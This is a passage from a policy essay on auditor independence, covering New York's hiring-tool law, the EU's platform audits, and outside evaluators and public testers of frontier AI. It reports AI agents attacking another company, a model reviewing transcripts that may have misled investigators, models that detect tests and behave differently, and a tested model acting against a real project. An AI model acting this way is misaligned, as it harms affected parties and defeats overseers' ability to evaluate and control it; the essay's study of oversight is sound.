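To keep auditors independent, the Act bans fees that depend on the result and limits the related services auditors can sell to platforms they audit. But the final version of the detailed rules added a sentence allowing a firm that audits a company's accounts to audit its platform as well. Terzis and colleagues ask whether PwC or EY would publish a negative report on a platform whose parent company also pays them for a financial audit. Subcontracting complicates independence further. An accounting firm may hire specialists to examine an algorithm, and specialists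 who want more work from the firm have a reason to soften their criticism. Even if they don't, the firm can leave that criticism out of its report.

The platform itself first proposes the benchmarks for judging its compliance. For example, a video platform that must reduce the risk that its recommendations harm teenagers might propose as its benchmark that a committee review the recommendation system twice a year. The auditor would then confirm that the committee met. If the auditor thinks this benchmark is weak, the rules provide for a conclusion of "positive with comments", which is still a kind of pass. A platform could also look for an auditor who is likely to make few comments.

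Terzis and colleagues worry most about the clause that lets auditors reach no conclusion on a duty. They expect auditors to use it for the questions that matter most to society and are hardest to answer, such as a platform's effect on democracy. The report would still look thorough because it covered all the easy questions.

While the Commission was drafting the rules, the platforms objected to a different requirement, that auditors reach *reasonable* assurance, the higher of the two levels used in financial auditing. Google argued that auditors would apply that standard inconsistently because the field has few settled rules. Booking.com said that other industries generally reserve it for subjects that are "highly quantitative (and even binary) in nature", but the Commission kept the requirement.

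Booking.com has a point. An auditor can be reasonably sure that a platform answered complaints on time, but much less sure that it reduced the risk to elections. However, lowering the level of assurance for every duty would also have let auditors do less work on the easy questions. Setting the level separately for each duty would have made more sense.

The accounting firms answer critics with a position they have held for more than a century, according to Terzis and colleagues. They support laws that require audits but resist laws that specify how to do them, because they regard their own judgement as paramount. This position is self-serving, but it has some merit, since nobody can write a checklist for a risk that nobody has thought of yet. Terzis and colleagues also want creative, open-ended methods, which need even more judgement. That conflicts somewhat with their complaint that benchmarks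 will vary from one auditor to the next. The real disagreement may be over whose judgement to trust, and whether outsiders can inspect it.

The European rules are better on that last point than the critique might suggest. The audit report must include the platform's contract with the auditor and details of the staff responsible, a requirement that remained despite objections from companies including Google. Terzis and colleagues would also have auditors list every document that the platform refused to hand over. The prediction about the market has proved only partly correct, because EY won Meta's business but a start-up and a consultancy also got work.

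### Where the two laws differ

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hiring and promotion tools that carry enough weight in the decision; the employer judges this | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users; the Commission names them |
| Criteria | A fixed formula for sex and race, with no pass mark | Every duty in the Act; the platform proposes the benchmarks |
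| Auditor | The employer or vendor chooses and pays; few limits on other services | The platform chooses and pays; limits on related services |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website; no central register | The audit and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed |
| Enforcement | A city department that relies on complaints; up to $1,500 per violation per day | The Commission, which can investigate on its own initiative; up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

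New York settled what to measure and left open who had to measure it. The EU did the reverse.

### Faults of auditing and faults of drafting

New York's mandatory audits failed, but most of the problems would have occurred whoever did the testing. If the law had let employers test their own tools, they could still have declared themselves exempt, and they would have had the same reason to hide a low ratio. The department would still have overlooked most of the problems in what they published. Missing data on sex and race would have hampered an employer's own staff or a city inspector as much as an outside auditor.

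Better drafting could fix several of these faults. Wright and colleagues suggest the law should cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to a public register, which would also stop them from overwriting last year's report with this year's. Neither change looks difficult, although a city can't do much about vendors outside its borders.

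Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which is riskier. It would fix an absurdity in the law, which requires a measurement but attaches no consequence to the result. But it would also create a reason to fake the result. Gujarat's pollution auditors reported suspiciously many readings just under the legal limit, and a New York auditor who can choose which rows of data to include could even more easily produce a ratio just above the minimum. Someone would therefore need to repeat a sample of the audits with the full data.

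The faults that the two laws share are the ones that come from outside auditing itself. Under both, the audited company picks the auditor, pays the fee and controls most of the evidence. A law can change who picks and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did, but neither New York nor the EU tried. Control of the evidence is harder to change. A vendor's own engineers don't have to negotiate for the hiring records, and a regulator can demand them, but New York's auditors had to ask an employer to ask a vendor. Without a legal right to the data, an outside auditor is less informed than either the vendor or the regulator.

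The vagueness of the European criteria is a separate problem. The Commission could have written the benchmarks itself instead of letting platforms propose them, which would probably have worked for complaint handling or advertising archives. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure harm to democracy, so the Commission would have had to invent a measure, and its own inspectors would have had as much difficulty as EY.

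## How independent are the evaluators of frontier AI companies?

The auditors of hiring tools and online platforms earn fees from the companies they audit. Outsiders who examine *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often take no payment from them. But they depend on these companies for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which nobody else can supply. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. In the simple model of an assessor's incentives, R (what the assessor loses by reporting bad news) is then future access instead of future fees.

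### What an evaluator gets to see

At the lowest level of access, *queries only*, an evaluator sends the model questions and tasks and reads the answers, much as a customer would. This can show that the model will do something dangerous, but it reveals little about why a model behaved well.

An evaluator with access to the *model's internals* can also study its parameters and the activity they produce. The evaluator might find a pattern of activity that appears when the model detects a possible test, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because a deceptive model that detects tests could appear harmless during them. Raw reasoning, the unedited text a model writes before it answers, is useful for the same purpose, but developers often hide it from customers.

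Access to *documents, logs and staff* is mainly useful for examining the company. An evaluator could check whether the company's monitoring covers every place where its employees run a model, or ask an engineer why nobody responded to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a new model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research therefore wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with the same access as its employees. It hopes to be one itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who the evaluator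 is.

Access is of little use to evaluators without time and skill. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit evaluator in the United States, have lacked both the time and the access for rigorous tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise matters too, and that others should be able to repeat their tests.

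### Four levels of assurance

A statement that outsiders "evaluated" a model can mean that they spent an afternoon sending it questions or three months reading the company's files. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such evaluations apart.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
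| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
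| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose a company that lied | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels presumably take longer, since an auditor who doesn't accept the company's word has to gather the evidence again. But AI systems keep changing, so Brundage and colleagues would require a new review after each major release or serious incident, along with periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance. Automatic monitoring would cover the time between reviews. An auditor's conclusion would lapse as soon as one of its main assumptions stopped being true.

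Financial auditing falls short of AAL-4, as Wirecard's deception of EY showed. AI evaluators also have fewer outside records than financial auditors do to check a company's claims against. This may be why Brundage and colleagues put research into the technology for AAL-3 and AAL-4 among their most urgent recommendations.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate, and they were unusually frank in their report about the conditions they worked under.

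The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the original plan was for two days at the end of July. After the investigators pointed out questions and gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

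OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would be effective. Related events outside the chosen dates were also excluded.

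On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected. Before the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total. METR says the extra data greatly strengthened the report. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, they would have had only the 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI selected.

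They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, although METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

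METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and spent about $400,000 of them on the investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR reports that the analysis contained errors that the investigators missed for some time, and that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR can't rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigators.

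### Two reports on one day

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the 91-page outside report. Forlini (2026) compares the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI covered everything from the lead-up to the attack to the days after it. It disclosed that it hadn't known what its agents had done until about a week later, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But it gave little technical evidence and left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

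METR and Redwood covered a much shorter period and gave much more evidence, including excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Outsiders therefore confirmed a good deal about the agents but very little about the company. OpenAI is the public's only source on why its monitoring failed and whether the new monitoring is any better.

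This seriously limits how far outside evaluators can hold companies to account. It is somewhat like an air crash investigation that may examine the aircraft but not the airline's maintenance department. Still, OpenAI voluntarily gave three outsiders a thousand unredacted records of its own product misbehaving, which few companies would do.

### The price of being invited back

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that OpenAI covered the computing costs of an inquiry into its own agents by providing free credits. This is less troubling than it sounds, because an evaluator that bought the credits would have become a $400,000 customer of the company it was investigating. OpenAI's control over how fast the investigators could work is a bigger problem. On the first visit, OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and by the third it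 had raised the limit to 400 million. METR found the increases very helpful. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by leaving the limit unchanged, without refusing any request.

METR explains in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this incentive affected judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions and supplying data, and call the investigation an excellent precedent.

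Few auditors would admit as much, and the admission is a reason to trust the investigators' honesty. It also makes clear that the prospect of future access influenced how they presented their findings, if not the findings themselves. Their motive was partly public-spirited, because outsiders can't investigate anything if companies stop inviting them. But whatever the motive, readers can't tell which sentences an auditor has softened to protect future access.

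### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and called on other frontier developers to do the same. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

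Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) describes the arrangement in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including on whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

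METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November, and they show how much a redaction clause can matter. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR.

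The public can examine only part of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

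Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which began in August. In October, it announced much narrower categories of information that it could redact. If those terms apply to later reports, METR should be able to publish more. That isn't certain, because one category is details of how Anthropic builds its models, which may include much of the evidence on the speed of its research.

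Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private, but PCAOB inspectors can check it. No equivalent body inspects METR's work, so if METR misread the redacted evidence, only Anthropic could notice. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" that would check evaluators' work in frontier AI.

METR has shown that it will disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR also published a result that weakened its own headline estimate, reporting that the apparent speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. These mild disagreements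 are evidence that METR doesn't merely repeat what Anthropic tells it, but they don't show how it would handle a finding that could stop a profitable release.

### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September soon after Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw at any time.

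The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic agreed to it. An abrupt expulsion is unlikely, because breaking a public promise would embarrass Anthropic and attract unwanted attention. The promise offers less protection against slower answers, fewer meetings or the agreement lapsing.

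The figures from METR's first assessment at least partly support the complaint about staff. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is roughly 1,100 hours, about half the time the ethics audit of AstraZeneca took. METR used those hours on one well-defined question, so it may have gone deeper than AstraZeneca's auditors did, but it could hardly have overseen the rest of Anthropic's safety work as well. Six people with continuing access can do more, but a company releasing several models a year will still produce records faster than they can read them.

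### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September and promised outsiders "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin with pilot projects: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models).

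The agreements are narrower than the pledge. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert attempts to align or control them during training, testing and internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

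Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

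Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo Research considers internal use a source of some of the most severe risks. The main model in the July incident was an internal research model, so if a team working under these terms had discovered its behaviour, the team could not have told the public.

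The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, and it could protect evaluators from managers much as an audit committee protects a financial auditor. But its directors are still responsible for the organisation whose models are being examined, and they don't have to publish anything.

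Reactions to the pilots were mixed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. But he thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge, because its announcement cited the weaker White House Accord and not the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep the pledge.

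### How the agreements compare with the Forum's conditions

A week after the two pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published an open letter on what embedded evaluation would need to be credible. More than a hundred people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

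- evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the company, and whose rewards don't depend on what they find
- several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, who can say where they disagree
- openness about methods, findings and terms, with a direct line to the company's board and only limited redactions
- protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report
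- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work

The table compares three of the agreements with the conditions on pay, access and publication.

| Condition | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (August) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Transluce at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward that depends on the findings | Met: no pay, about $400,000 in free credits | Met in the first assessment: no pay, free tokens | Met: no pay, free computing |
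| Access like that of senior employees | Not met: OpenAI supplied data on request | Roughly met, by Anthropic's account | Not met: selected models, tests and records |
| Redaction only for critical interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property | Not met: any non-public information | Closer: narrow categories, but any non-public information in the first assessment | Not met: any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
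| Openness about the terms | Largely met: METR described the terms and flagged redactions | Largely met: METR can say whether redactions were justified | Largely met: Transluce can report refusals and say whether redactions affected its conclusions |

Evaluators have done best at being open about their own limits, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". A company gives up little by granting the right to disclose these limits, because the evaluator can say that something is missing but not what it is. The right is still somewhat useful, because a reader who knows that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence will rightly trust METR's estimate less than one who assumes the report is complete.

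The Forum's condition on redaction is also weaker than it looks, because it allows a company to protect critical interests in intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that information useful to its competitors qualifies. A report could then lose most of its best evidence and still meet the condition. Having an independent person decide whether each redaction is necessary would probably protect the public better than a longer list of permitted reasons.

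Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition for these agreements to meet. A contract can bar a company from suing an evaluator over an honest report, but it is difficult to write one that obliges the company to sign another contract afterwards. Only a rule that requires every frontier developer to admit evaluators, without choosing which ones, would remove the threat that a company will refuse to sign again.

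### Donors, jobs and friends

Some evaluators refuse companies' money, but critics think their other sources of funding are compromised too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations, and people who move between the companies and their evaluators.

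He mainly criticizes AEF-1, the Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluation, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. He finds several gaps in it. Its check on employment misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules on family, friends and former colleagues are soft, and no rule covers an evaluator's hope of future access.

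Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented example. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. He then evaluates his sister's company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is a caricature and doesn't show that any real evaluator has behaved this way, but it shows how a standard can rule out fees and shareholdings while allowing stronger ties.

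Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are public. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to turn down the work if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, the lead author of the four assurance levels.

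The usual reply is that hardly anyone else could do the work. Anthropic lists expertise in frontier models first among an evaluator's qualifications, and most people acquire it at a frontier company or by working with people who are at one. A strict ban on former employees would therefore leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". These measures seem sensible, and a waiting period would have covered the brother's job offer. They do not address friendships between evaluators and company staff, which seem hard to regulate.

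Anthropic's definition of independence is stricter than its practice. The company says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's laptops, with free use of Anthropic's models. Adan and colleagues say evaluators should be free of undue influence from whoever supplies their infrastructure, and this arrangement at least raises the question of whether METR is. However, sensitive records are safer on the company's machines than on an outsider's, so some operational dependence is probably unavoidable for evaluators who want to see them.

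### Do the evaluators all think alike?

Social ties and common funders could also give evaluators a shared view of which dangers matter. The projects themselves are some evidence of this. Transluce is examining tests for deception, Apollo Research is looking for attempts to subvert control, and METR's first assessment at Anthropic concerned the automation of AI research. All three reflect worries about AI systems escaping human control. A woman rejected by the job-screening program could not learn from any of these projects whether a frontier model inside it had treated her fairly.

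Evaluators also tend to write the rules for evaluation. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the four assurance levels, and staff from METR and Transluce signed the Forum's letter. Evaluators are obvious people to consult, but they are also likely to propose standards that organisations like their own can meet.

A shared outlook could bias evaluators' findings in either direction. People who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to report danger when they see it, and may see it too readily. They may also sympathise with company employees who share their fears, and give the company the benefit of the doubt. The clearest risk is that they won't look for problems that none of them worries about, as happened with demographic differences in NIST's face recognition tests.

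More variety among evaluators would help, and the Forum asks for it. Its signatories are more varied than the current evaluators, and include Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades audit of face recognition, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. Anthropic has added a biosecurity organisation and a consultancy, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. But the companies still choose which outsiders to admit, so a company could include several viewpoints and leave out the one that would cause it the most trouble.

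### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An evaluator can be independent, skilled and free to publish without changing anything. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and looked for public evidence that anyone had responded to them.

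The researchers classified a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met a test of significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding.

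They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but that only one case led to binding action.

The true share of warnings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A developer may fix a fault quietly, perhaps to avoid advertising a weakness, or fix it in the next model without crediting the outsider who found it, and the study would count both as no response. Casper also signed the Forum's letter and helped write the assurance levels, so he isn't a neutral observer of this debate, although the counts would be awkward for anyone who wants to present outside evaluation as a success.

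But a fix that nobody can see does little for public confidence. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for verifying the fixes. Large online platforms in Europe already have to adopt their auditor's recommendations or explain why they won't. A frontier developer could accept the same duty in its next contract with an evaluator. This would be a small commitment compared with granting deeper access, and the public would at least learn which warnings the company had rejected.

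## Could a public body do the evaluating instead?

A frontier developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose report it disliked, but it can't turn away a regulator that has a legal right to examine its models. A public body also doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it may have staff cleared to see state secrets. But it answers to politicians and may struggle to hire people who understand AI. How much these points matter depends on the public body's job.

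### Approving, testing and supervising

Some public bodies decide whether a product may go on sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical AI devices, so vendors have to satisfy them. One drawback is delay. Another is that an authority that approved a faulty product has to admit its own mistake before withdrawing the product.

Other public bodies test products but can't block them. NIST's face recognition tests worked this way, and so do the British and American governments' tests of frontier models. Such a body can start work without a new law and look into whatever worries it. But it relies on the company, another authority or the public to act on an alarming result.

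A public body can also leave the evaluating to private auditors and supervise them, as the PCAOB does in American accounting. It then needs only enough staff to re-examine a sample of audits, which makes supervision the cheapest option when thousands of products need checking. But people may have relied on a bad audit for a year before the supervisor finds it.

### What a public body can offer

The simplest argument for a public body is that vendors have less financial leverage over it. Some regulators charge vendors a fee, as commissioned auditors do, but a vendor that dislikes the result can't apply to a more lenient regulator the next year.

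A legislature can also give a public body the right to demand evidence. The EU's AI Office has had this right over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office first asks for documents. If they are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, with access that may extend to the source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes and, in the extreme case, make the company withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

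Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the office investigate a systemic risk without assessing compliance, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An evaluation under Article 92 could therefore look much like a private audit, except that the company would have no say in who did it and could be fined for refusing access.

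The third argument is secrecy. To judge whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, the evaluator has to know which of its answers would work, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. A detailed report could also pass on dangerous information that the tester got from the model. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American government's testing centre has agreements with companies that allow tests in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and companies often provide versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. A private auditor could do similar work, but only with security clearances from the government.

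### Access by law and access by agreement

Neither the American nor the British institute has the AI Office's powers. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are based on updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

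President Trump added a second scheme in June with Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The scheme is voluntary and doesn't let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September.

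The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in a July report that this leaves a gap between testing and enforcement. It called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

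| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do companies give it access? | They agree to | They agree to | The law requires it |
| Can it test models before release? | Yes, if the company cooperates | Yes, if the company cooperates | Its legal power seems to begin when a model reaches the market |
| What can it do about a bad result? | Tell the company and the public | Tell the company and the rest of the government | Order changes, impose fines or have the model withdrawn |

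The AI Office starts late because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The office might therefore have had no right to examine the main model in OpenAI's July incident. The weaker institutes can see such models earlier if companies are willing to show them.

### What the UK institute has found

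The AI Security Institute's (AISI) published findings give some idea of what a public tester can discover. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In one set of tests, AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. It found that this length had been doubling every few months and that the pace had increased. In a December 2025 report quoted in the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, AISI found that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them.

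These results are useful, and other governments have asked to learn from them. They provide less evidence about AISI's objectivity, because a company may be pleased when a government confirms how capable its model is. It would be harder for AISI to publish a finding that a company had broken a safety promise, because the company could then stop cooperating, as it could with METR.

Public testers also make mistakes. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing acted against a real software project.

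### Staff and pay

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team that developed the system. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". This standard is hard for any auditor to meet, especially a government that has to recruit from the same small group of people as the AI companies but pays on civil service scales.

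The AI Security Institute (AISI), which has got further than most public bodies, says it has over 100 technical staff and a "unique structure within the government so we can operate like a startup". Its need for a special structure suggests that the usual one would not have worked. Some of its senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a public body can have the same social ties to companies as private evaluators do.

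The AI Office has more legal power but apparently too few people to use it widely. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed regulator tends to rely on the company's own documents. Article 92 adds to this reliance to some extent, because the office may evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the documents insufficient, which requires staff to read them closely.

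### Political direction

The American centre's recent history is the best evidence for the critics' worry about politics. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

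In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources quoted by the Wall Street Journal (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). By November it still wasn't publishing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had already been asked to report there informally.

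Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and none of them alleges that anybody changed a test result. A White House official gave The Information an innocent explanation for the move, poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its findings are intact.

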